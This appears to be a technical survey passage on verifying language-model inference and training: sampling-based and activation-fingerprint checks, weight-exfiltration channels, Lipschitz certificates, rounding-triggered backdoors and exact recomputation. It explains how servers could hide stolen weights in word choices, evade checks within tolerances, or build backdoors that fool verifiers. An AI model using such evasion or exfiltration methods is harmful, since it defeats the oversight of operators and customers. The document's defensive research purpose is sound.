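The prover must not control the seed, because it could otherwise try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best, and every token would still score zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes a trusted source of randomness that ties each seed to its request, and a limit on how often the prover can start again. Backdoors in starting weights pose a similar problem, since a verifier who accepts the trainer's random numbers reproduces the backdoor exactly.

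### Large and persistent changes

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, with the model on one GPU or split across four. Each dishonest run changed one setting. One stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, another stored the model's cache (the attention values it saves from earlier tokens) in 8 bits, a third used the wrong seed, and a fourth used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

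The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The last four columns count only tolerances that would reject fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| Change | All tolerances, 300 tokens | Under 1% false alarms, 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
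|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.922 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.556 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first column gives the best-known result, that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A verifier who audits many customers has to keep false alarms rare, so they would want closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a page or two of text.

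Differences between the honest GPUs hid the temperature change. The choice of honest setups also affected the other rows. Karvonen and colleagues left out a fifth honest setup, which used HuggingFace, because its largest scores on this model were about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. A tolerance loose enough to accept HuggingFace would also have accepted the 8-bit cache.

Token-DiFR also withstood a simple attempt at evasion. A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how surprising the provider's tokens are on average to the verifier's model. A provider can evade it by compressing the model and then lowering the temperature until the average surprise returns to the honest level. This made the simpler check barely better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because the seed determines almost every token and adjusting the average doesn't make them all match.

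The simulated bugs were closer to rare tampering. For 1% of tokens, the sampler picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates without weighting them by the model's scores. Token-DiFR found both bugs in Llama-3.1-8B with modest amounts of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average Token-DiFR score couldn't separate the top-2 bug from honest runs until the verifier set every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores to zero, so that only rare, large deviations counted. The AUC was then 1 with 10,000 tokens.

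Those 10,000 tokens contained about 100 affected ones, and the faulty sampler often picked the correct token anyway. The best cap on the scores was the 99.9th percentile for compression and the 99.999th for rare bugs. In some tests, a suitable cap cut the number of tokens the verifier needed by more than a factor of five, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions of the score side by side.

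### One altered token

All these changes affect either every token or a steady 1% of them, so evidence accumulates as the verifier reads more text. A provider who wants to reverse one recommendation needs to change far fewer tokens.

The published score statistics allow a rough estimate of what the average could detect. When an A100 ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly and the verifier used an H200, the scores averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the scores were independent, the average over 1,000 tokens would vary by about 0.008 (0.25/√1,000) from batch to batch. One altered token with a score of 4 adds 0.004 to the average, half the ordinary variation. A 4-bit model raised the average to 0.05, which is 0.03 above the honest level and nearly four times the ordinary variation. A tolerance low enough to reject the single altered token would also reject a large share of honest batches.

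If the verifier instead judged each token separately, it could not pick out one dishonest token from the honest tokens that also score high. In the same honest run, the verifier's filter excluded 0.11% of the prover's tokens, giving them an infinite score, and one in 1,000 of the rest scored above 4. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would contain about 550 honest tokens with an infinite score. When both parties used the same H200 setup, the filter excluded only 0.01%, which would be about 50 tokens in the same thousand answers, and only one in 10,000 of the rest scored above 0.91. Matching the hardware therefore helps far more than lowering the limit on mismatched hardware.

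A provider who replaces a whole answer is much easier to catch, provided the verifier checks that answer. In the wrong-seed test, 100 tokens were enough for an AUC of 0.9999, even though the text came from the correct model. Short decisions, such as one word on a loan application, are hard to check because the verifier has only one or two tokens to judge.

The verifier also has to pick an altered answer to check. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related audit that compares the provider's logits with those of a full-precision reference. The paper assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, because cheating to save money is only profitable at scale. At that rate, a check that recognises only 1% of altered answers needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of detection. If the provider alters one answer in a million, the same check needs about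 300 million.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the verifier needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. One scored close to their 16-bit reference, and another, which advertised an 8-bit model, scored like one. The other three scored higher, though two of them used an older prompt format that probably explains much of the difference. This audit can expose honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could evade it by running the correct model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

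### Compressed activations

Because tokens are a coarse signal, Activation-DiFR compares activations instead. An activation vector in a modern language model has at least 4,096 numbers per token, too many to send with every answer, so the prover sends a compressed version.

Both parties use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with D columns for the D numbers in the activation vector and a much smaller number of rows, k. The prover multiplies its activation vector a by P and sends the k results, called a fingerprint. The verifier computes its own vector â, compresses it in the same way, and measures

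‖Pa − Pâ‖

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections like this roughly preserve distances between vectors, up to a known scale factor. A large difference in the activations therefore almost always produces a large difference between the fingerprints.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, activation fingerprints needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, compared with 300 tokens for Token-DiFR. Detecting the 8-bit cache took 16 tokens instead of thousands. But at low false-alarm rates, the fingerprints rarely detected the wrong seed or the changed temperature, because neither setting affects how the model computes activations for a given text.

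The amount of data the prover had to send depended on numerical noise. Detecting the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 required 0.28 bytes per token when both parties used H200s, and 7.25 bytes, or 26 times as much, when the prover used an A100. TOPLOC, an earlier scheme that sends the largest activations, needed 0.56 and 32 bytes in the same two settings.

Activation-DiFR is meant to catch providers who save money by running a worse model. Such a provider would also have to run the correct model to produce valid fingerprints, which removes the saving. It offers less protection against a provider who doesn't mind the cost, because that provider computes the fingerprints itself and knows the matrix P in advance. If P has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, it maps a 4,064-dimensional space of changes to zero, and any of those changes would pass even at a tolerance of zero. To close this gap, the provider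 has to commit to its activations before the verifier draws the random numbers for P.

### The chance that a change passes a random check

Suppose the prover has committed to a vector that differs from the correct one by a deliberate change Δ. The verifier now draws a vector w of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It multiplies both vectors by w and accepts if the two results differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The difference is

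w·Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_DΔ_D

Each term is normal with mean 0 and variance Δᵢ². Variances of independent terms add up, and a sum of independent normal numbers is normal, so the whole sum has variance Δ₁² + … + Δ_D², which is ‖Δ‖². The difference therefore behaves like ‖Δ‖ times a single standard normal number Z, and the change passes with probability

P(|Z| ≤ ε/‖Δ‖) = 2Φ(ε/‖Δ‖) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most x. When the change is much larger than the tolerance, only values of Z very close to zero pass. The bell curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, around zero, and the accepted interval has a width of 2ε/‖Δ‖. The probability is therefore roughly

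0.8 × ε/‖Δ‖

If the verifier repeats the check with fresh random numbers, the probabilities of passing multiply. At a tolerance of 1, a change of size 10 has an 8% chance of passing one check and about a 4 × 10⁻⁵ chance of passing four. Cutting the tolerance to 0.1 lowers the first probability tenfold, to 0.8%, and the second ten-thousandfold, to about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

| Size of the change, relative to the tolerance | Passes one check | Passes four checks |
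|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.8% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 times | 8% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Equal | 68% | 22% |
| One third | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| One tenth | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Repeating the check does little to catch changes smaller than the tolerance. A change one third the size of the tolerance would still have about a 76% chance of passing all 100 checks.

Noise between honest runs limits how small ε can be. If honest runs differ by a vector of length η, the same formula gives the chance that an honest prover passes. Setting ε to 4η rejects an honest prover in about one check out of 16,000. A deliberate change much larger than the noise then passes one check with a probability of about 3.2 × η/‖Δ‖. A change 1,000 times the size of the noise passes four checks about once in ten billion attempts, but a change the size of the noise passes as easily as the noise does. The random check takes fewer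 resources than comparing every number, but both methods miss changes that small.

### Verifiable attention

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (June 2026) builds this kind of check into a working system called VeriAttn. An enclave in the main processor hands the attention step of a language model to an untrusted GPU and checks the results. Most of that work is multiplying large matrices. When the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the enclave draws a secret random vector w and compares A(Bw) with Cw. This requires only a few matrix-vector multiplications, which take far less computation than multiplying two matrices. A second check covers the exponentials, using the fact that the logarithm of a product of exponentials is the sum of the exponents.

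Each row of the error C − AB takes the place of Δ in the derivation, and the largest row determines the bound on the chance of passing the check. VeriAttn's tolerance is twice the largest difference seen in honest runs, and the enclave repeats each check ten times. On Qwen3-14B, checking was 11 to 20 times faster than recomputing the same step in the enclave.

To test the checks, the experimenters altered random entries in the GPU's results by 1% of their value, or by 0.01 if the entry was smaller than 1. The enclave detected all 1,000 altered runs for each check and rejected none of 1,000 honest ones. But the GPU worked in float16, whose unit roundoff is about 0.05%, so each alteration was roughly 20 times as large as the error from one rounding. The test therefore confirms the top rows of the table but provides little evidence about the bottom ones.

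To justify counting changes within the error budget as noise, the paper cites research showing that language models often tolerate low-precision arithmetic. It also reports an output-quality test in which four models each generated 100 tokens. All the tokens matched the reference, and no logit was off by more than 0.0031. These were honest runs, but an attacker can choose the direction of a change. In the TAO tests, activation changes within the narrowest empirical thresholds moved Qwen3-8B's logits by 0.77 on average. VeriAttn also carries accepted results into the next layer, so an attacker could add a permitted change at every layer.

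Within one answer, the enclave also checks every token's matrix products with the same random vectors. A change that passes at one token will pass at later ones too, so the probabilities of passing don't multiply across tokens as they would with fresh random vectors.

### Hidden messages in the output

A compromised server could also leak information through deviations that stay within a tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues consider a server that hides parts of the model's weights in its choice of words, for an accomplice among the customers to collect. Their defence logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server re-checks a random sample with the Token-DiFR score.

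The tolerance limits how much information an attacker can send through an answer, whatever method they use. If the verifier would accept n tokens at some position, the choice among them can convey at most log₂ n bits, which is zero for one token and three for eight. The limit for the whole answer is the sum over its positions. A tighter tolerance lowers this limit by reducing the number of acceptable tokens.

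For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues found that their check limits hidden information to less than 0.5% of the output, which slows theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. If servers send out about 1 terabyte of data a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If the rate is per token, 1% means about five false alarms in a 500-token answer, while 0.01% means about one in every 20 such answers.

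Some capacity remains because rounding noise leaves more than one acceptable token at about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of these, an answer can carry up to about 0.02 bits per token. Tightening the tolerance enough to remove this capacity would also reject honest servers, because they differ at those positions. Exact recomputation would remove it, because every position would then have a single correct token.

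The verifier can still make the remaining capacity riskier to use by pooling evidence across answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found mismatches in 0.40% to 1.75% of honestly generated tokens across four models. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. Their monitor instead records, for each of seven limits, whether an answer contains a mismatch with a score gap above that limit, and compares how often this happens with the rate in trusted runs.

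For each limit, the monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 10% and λ is 2.2, a mismatch roughly triples the evidence, and an answer without one reduces it by about a fifth. For an honest server, these effects cancel out on average. If a dishonest server produces a mismatch in 30% of answers, the evidence for this limit reaches 200 after about 35 answers.

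The monitor raises an alarm when the average evidence across the seven limits reaches 200. Because an honest server's evidence doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever gets that high is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay the same as in the trusted runs.

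In simulations, the monitor never raised an alarm on honest traffic. It detected every server without the verifier's seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Servers with the seed were harder to detect, and how much harder depended on the model's noise. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every server leaking 0.026 bits per token, after about 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about three times as many honest mismatches, it detected none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

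Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit this channel but not remove it. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000.

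## Lipschitz bounds: when a small difference is provably harmless

Verifiers usually set a tolerance from the size of the differences between honest runs, without knowing whether a harmful change could fit inside it. If they could prove that no change within the tolerance can alter the model's answer, a prover would gain nothing by hiding a change there, and verifiers would have no reason to tighten the tolerance further.

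Proving that a small difference is harmless requires a limit on how much the rest of the model can magnify it. A function has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size d in its input changes its output by at most L times d. The function 3x has a constant of 3. The exponential function has none, because it gets steeper without limit. A matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU, a step in many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

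### The safety condition

Suppose the verifier compares activations after every layer and accepts a difference of Euclidean length up to τᵢ at layer i. Let Lᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of the map from the output of layer i to the logits. A prover who changes only layer i can move each logit by at most Lᵢτᵢ.

If the prover changes several layers, imagine undoing the changes one at a time, starting with the last. Undoing the change at layer i moves each logit by at most Lᵢτᵢ, so all the changes together move it by at most the sum of these amounts. In the worst case, the top token's score falls by the whole sum and a rival's score rises by as much. The model's choice is therefore safe if

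2 × (L₁τ₁ + L₂τ₂ + … + Lₙτₙ) < logit gap

The factor of 2 can shrink to √2 because two logits cannot both move by the full length of the change. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* uses this smaller factor.

Take numbers close to those in the TAO tests: 36 layers, a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ at each layer and a logit gap of 18. If every layer has a constant of 1, each logit can move by at most 36 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00036, and the answer is safe by a huge margin. If every layer has a constant of 2, a change after the first layer can double 35 times on its way to the logits, a change after the second layer 34 times, and so on. The bound becomes

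(2³⁵ + 2³⁴ + … + 2 + 1) × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 690,000

which is useless, since real logits come nowhere near that size. The table adds two values in between.

| Constant of each layer | Limit on each logit's movement at τ = 10⁻⁵ | Largest τ that is safe for a gap of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00036 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.035 | 0.0025 |
| 1.5 | 44 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 690,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Honest differences in those tests ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. With a constant of 1.5, the verifier would need a tolerance near the bottom of that range, and with a constant of 2 it would need a tolerance thousands of times smaller. Tightening the tolerance hardly helps, because cutting τ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ raises the largest constant that satisfies the condition only from about 1.43 to 1.53.

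### Why the constants explode

A constant of 1 per layer is unrealistic for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each block adds its result to its input, so it computes x + f(x). If f has a constant of 0.5, the best general bound for the block is 1.5.

The standard way to bound a whole network is to multiply the bounds of its layers. If one layer can lengthen a change by a factor of 2 and the next by a factor of 3, the two together can lengthen it by at most 6. They reach 6 only if the change that the first layer lengthens most comes out in the direction that the second layer lengthens most. Real layers rarely line up like that, so the product overstates the danger a little more with every layer. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Yao and colleagues bounded only single operators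 for a similar practical reason.

The bound for each layer can be loose too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found that quick formulas for the spectral norm overestimated it by a factor of 4 to 16 in each hidden layer of some small classifiers. Across all the layers, these factors multiplied to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. A slower method called Gram iteration removes nearly all of this overestimate. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time, then applies a quick formula and takes square roots to undo the squaring. For a matrix with 512 rows, the quick formula is too high by a factor of at most about 23, and 12 rounds reduce the excess to less than 0.1%. The looseness from multiplying the layers' bounds together remains.

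*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard form of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has no Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on products between the vectors. The proof can be illustrated with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10. The products between the first token and the others are all zero, so it weights all three equally and its average is 0. If its value changes to 0.001, it gives slightly more weight to 10 and less to −10, and the average moves by about 0.067, or 67 times the change. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the same change moves the average by about 6.7. The factor grows with the spread of the other tokens,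 and nothing in the formula limits that spread.

Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention, based on distances between vectors, that does have a Lipschitz constant. A verifier can't apply it to an existing model, because the model would have to be trained with it from the start. In the Euclidean norm, the bound on its constant also still grows faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

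### Bounds around one input

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that this restriction is mild, because a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. The constant may still be very large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds for attention grow with the length of the text and the size of the activations.

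A verifier who reruns a computation only needs the Lipschitz constant to hold in a small region around the actual run, because the prover's activations have to stay within the tolerance of the recomputed ones. This local constant can be far smaller than a global one, but the verifier has to compute it again for every input.

The same approach gives a safe tolerance for weights. For the last layer, the earlier estimate of how far a per-element tolerance ε lets an attacker shift an output is exact, and the sensitivities are simply the layer's inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A logit therefore moves by at most

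ε × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs of typical size 0.5, the sum in brackets is 500. A logit gap of 3 is then safe for any ε below 0.003.

Changes to earlier layers have to pass through ReLU steps, which respond differently to positive and negative numbers. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if the number y entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0.75y and at most 0.75(y + 1). Replacing every ReLU with these lines gives a lower limit on the top score and upper limits on all the others. A binary search then finds the largest ε that keeps the top score's lower limit above the others' upper limits.

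This ε is certified, meaning that any change within it provably leaves the answer for that input unchanged. The true limit may be higher because the linear bounds are not exact. When several layers change at once, their effects interact and the method must use wider ranges. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives similar worst-case limits for changes to one layer, selected layers or all layers.

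*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* works with the Euclidean norm of the whole weight change. The change has to be at least

logit gap / (√2 × L)

to alter an answer, where L now measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights. One test used a ResNet-18 image classifier with a backdoor that stays dormant until someone prunes the model, which means setting a share of its weights to zero to save computation. For one image, the gap was 2.55 and L was about 564, so a change shorter than about 0.0032 should be harmless. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020 and left the answer alone. The answer flipped at 17%, where the change was 0.091, about 29 times the limit. But pruning isn't aimed at any particular answer, and an attacker who chose the change deliberately could probably have managed with much less.

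A limit of 0.0032 is also hard to meet in practice. Spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, it allows each weight to change by about 0.000001. Storing a weight of 0.01 in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.00004, so an honest provider who converted the model to that format would probably fail the check.

L in this test was only the slope at the model's current weights, and the slope may be steeper nearby, so even this limit falls short of a proof. The same is true of the paper's largest test, on Phi-2, a transformer with 2.7 billion weights. The estimates suggested that someone could compress its matrices from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 (the rank counts the independent directions a matrix uses) without changing its answers on the tested examples. The more cautious Lipschitz version stopped at about 2,100. The paper presents the Phi-2 figures as a guide to which layers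 are sensitive, not as a certificate. Murray mentions Lipschitz certificates for models with a billion parameters, but those cover changes to the input, not to the weights or activations.

### Certificates that ignore rounding

Nearly all such proofs assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does. Murray tested whether this matters for certificates against changes to the input. These certify an input x up to a distance ε if the logit gap is larger than L × ε, where L is a global Lipschitz constant. L usually overstates the network's sensitivity, so the certificates might have had enough margin to cover rounding errors.

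A certifier can declare a point safe up to some distance ε even though the running network classifies another point within that distance differently. Murray's search found such failures in all three classifiers it was tried on, which recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The search starts from an ordinary test image, finds a similar one that the network classifies differently, and looks for a failure along the line between the two. The failures were not ordinary bugs, because a computer-checked proof had already shown that the certifying program was correct. That proof assumed the network was computed in exact arithmetic, but the running network rounds its results.

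In float32 the distances were far too small to matter in practice. They grew in bfloat16 and float16, where some were large enough to be meaningful for images of digits. A few tiny ones remained even in float64. Murray also deliberately altered the three models, which then gave false certificates to 24, 204 and 370 ordinary test images at the standard distances.

Correcting the certificates takes more than a smaller L, because a network in floating-point arithmetic has no useful Lipschitz constant. Its output moves in steps, so two almost identical inputs can give outputs a whole step apart. Murray's proof therefore starts from the floating-point result at x, moves to the exact result at x, uses the Lipschitz constant to reach the exact result at the changed input, and then returns to floating point. Both crossings need an allowance for rounding, so the condition becomes

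logit gap − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ covers the original input and E₂ covers every input within ε of it. To compute these allowances, the certifier goes through the network one layer at a time. The error after a layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, plus the layer's own new rounding error, which follows the worst-case bound for sums. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.

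The corrected certifier rejected all the counterexamples, and on the deliberately altered models it certified nothing at the standard distances. The table shows the share of test inputs it could still certify for the ordinary models. EMNIST-ByClass is a set of handwritten letters and digits. For the last column, Murray also ran each model in float64 and measured how far the float32 activations were from the float64 ones. This measured difference replaces part of the worst-case allowance.

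| Classifier | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32, worst-case allowance | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The correction caused little loss except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the distance the certificate must cover. The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost little. In float64 the correction caused no loss.

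The certifier could not certify any input in float16. Its error formula is useful only when the length of a sum times the unit roundoff is below 1, and for CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs in float16 the product is 1.5. Language models often have activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and run in bfloat16, where the product is 16. Many chips add up 16-bit products in float32, and Murray expects that a theory that accounted for this would make certificates possible in those formats. The tested networks were also much smaller than language models. One of the larger ones had five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4 million weights.

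For a verifier who reruns a model, the equivalent repair is to add the worst-case rounding error ρᵢ of the verifier's own computation to each tolerance τᵢ. The logits then stay within

L₁(τ₁ + ρ₁) + … + Lₙ(τₙ + ρₙ)

of the exact ones. This puts a limit on what a tighter tolerance can prove. For language models, the worst-case bounds in the TAO tests were far larger than the honest differences, so ρ dominates the sum. If τ is 10⁻⁵ and ρ is 10⁻³, halving the tolerance shrinks the whole sum by only 0.5%.

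### Models that exploit rounding

The supplier of a model can also build it so that rounding errors decide its behaviour. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* to deceive a program that proves whether small changes to an image can alter its label. Their network includes a neuron that adds two huge weights, ω and −ω, and 1. The exact sum is 1, but in float64, if ω is above 2⁵³, adding the 1 to ω first loses it to rounding and the sum is 0.

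They used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. Whenever the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the backdoor shifted the network's answer to the next digit. The deployed network added the numbers in an order that kept the 1, so the backdoor worked. The proving program added them in another order, which lost the 1, so the switch stayed off in its calculation. It reported that small changes could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the clean network, but the true figure for the backdoored network was 100%.

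Weights of 10¹⁷ are easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also replaced each one with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50 layers, each weight only needs to be about 2.

In that attack, the error was in the checking program, but other constructions make the deployed model itself depend on rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, gave a digit classifier a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. With the same weights, the classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in float64 and 0.11% in float32. A second version depended on the order of addition. On one GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. None of the ten verifier setups they tried detected the precision-triggered backdoor or the hardest of the order-triggered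 ones.

Both results of the first neuron fall within a worst-case bound. The absolute values of the neuron's three terms add up to about 2²⁵, so the bound for float32 allows an error of about 4, and the two results differ by 1. A prover could run the committed model in the setting that triggers the backdoor, without altering any numbers, and win any dispute over that neuron.

Even a difference as small as rounding error can change a network's answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, built a small network with two outputs. One is fixed at 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a neuron that is always 0 in exact arithmetic, so the first output should always be larger. In float32, rounding can push the neuron above 10⁻⁷ and change the answer. Jia and Rinard found inputs that did this on all five CPU and GPU implementations they tested,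 although a verifier had declared the network robust. They also show how to disguise the construction by multiplying the outputs by 10⁷ and limiting them to ±2, so that they look like ordinary scores.

A difference of 10⁻⁷ at one neuron would pass every activation tolerance in the TAO tests, and later layers would then magnify it ten million times while computing everything correctly. A valid Lipschitz bound would show that the safety condition fails, because the constant from that neuron onwards is at least 10⁷. This is an advantage of bounds over attack experiments, which are designed on the assumption that whoever built the model was honest.

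Zombori and colleagues propose a defence that takes little computation, adding a tiny random amount to every weight. With relative noise of 10⁻⁹, weights of 10¹⁷ and −10¹⁷ no longer cancel but leave a remainder of around 10⁸, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the remainder is negative, the backdoor stays off permanently. If it is positive, the switch no longer depends on rounding, so the proving program can detect the backdoor. In their test of the positive case, the program found it for 98.3% of test images. The noise didn't change the clean network's accuracy, even at a relative size of 10⁻⁶.

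The verifier has to draw the noise, since a supplier who chose it could pick values that preserve the cancellation. Both parties also have to treat the noisy model as the official one and hash it. The noise must be larger than the format's rounding, so noise of 10⁻⁹ would disappear in float32. The defence should also disrupt the neuron that detects precision, which relies on the same cancellation, but Szász and colleagues did not test it and offer no defence of their own. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks exist, and there is no reason to expect noise this small to protect against backdoors that work in exact arithmetic, such as the cryptographic ones.

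Adding a safety margin to the certificate, such as certifying a network up to a distance of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, isn't a general solution either. Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed margin is large enough, because the supplier can scale the network's scores at will.

Another approach is to restrict the numbers a model can use. If every activation is a multiple of a step s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀ × s₁. If both steps are 0.01, the possible results are 0.0001 apart. As long as the rounding error stays below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result on any machine. A tolerance of 0.00005 leaves no room for a deliberate change, because the smallest possible one is 0.0001. This works only for models that already use such steps.

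### What a bound covers

A certificate for activations or weights covers one run of the model on one input. Each new token needs another run with its own logit gap, so the verifier has to check the condition again. If the prover altered the cached attention values of earlier tokens within the tolerance, those changes carry over into the next run, and a bound that assumes a clean cache does not account for them.

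A certificate for ordinary inputs also doesn't cover inputs with a trigger. Suppose a verifier proves that a change of 0.002 per weight cannot alter a classifier's answers on 10,000 test images. The backdoor of Garg and colleagues could still fit within that tolerance, because it acts only on images with its trigger patch, and the verifier doesn't know which patch to test.

A correct bound also can't be smaller than a shift that the TAO attacks have already achieved, which averaged 0.77 logits on Qwen3-8B even under the narrowest thresholds. No proof could certify tokens with a smaller gap than that.

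At an exact tie the gap is zero, so no positive tolerance satisfies the condition. Ties are not rare in coarse formats. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the top two tokens can easily receive the same score. A tie-break rule like TAO's doesn't help, since the smallest permitted change can undo the tie.

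## Exact recomputation: rounding logs and GPU emulation

With a tolerance of zero, the verifier accepts a result only if every bit matches its own. If 1,000 steps each match exactly, the final result matches too, so no drift builds up between checkpoints. No positive tolerance guarantees this. The hard part is getting honest runs to match exactly. The prover can log how its hardware rounded, both parties can use software that runs every operation in the same order, or the verifier can emulate the prover's chip.

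### Logging how the hardware rounded

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, considered a client who pays a company to train a model and later asks an auditor to repeat the training. Rounding errors first appear in the last digits of a number, so the company and the auditor both compute in float64 and round each layer's results to float32 before passing them on. This usually removes the differences between their GPUs' results.

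Rounding fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to two decimal places, the trainer's 0.12501 becomes 0.13 but the auditor's 0.12499 becomes 0.12, and the difference carries into all later computation. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded up, and the auditor corrects its own result to 0.13.

But the auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 0.13002 and the auditor gets 0.12998, both round to 0.13, though the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. Copying "down" would turn the auditor's result into 0.12. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results close to the midpoint between two rounded values and marks all the others "ignore".

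With this log, every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights. The tests covered training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log took up 18 to 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 for ResNet-50. The full ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its log would fill around 7 terabytes.

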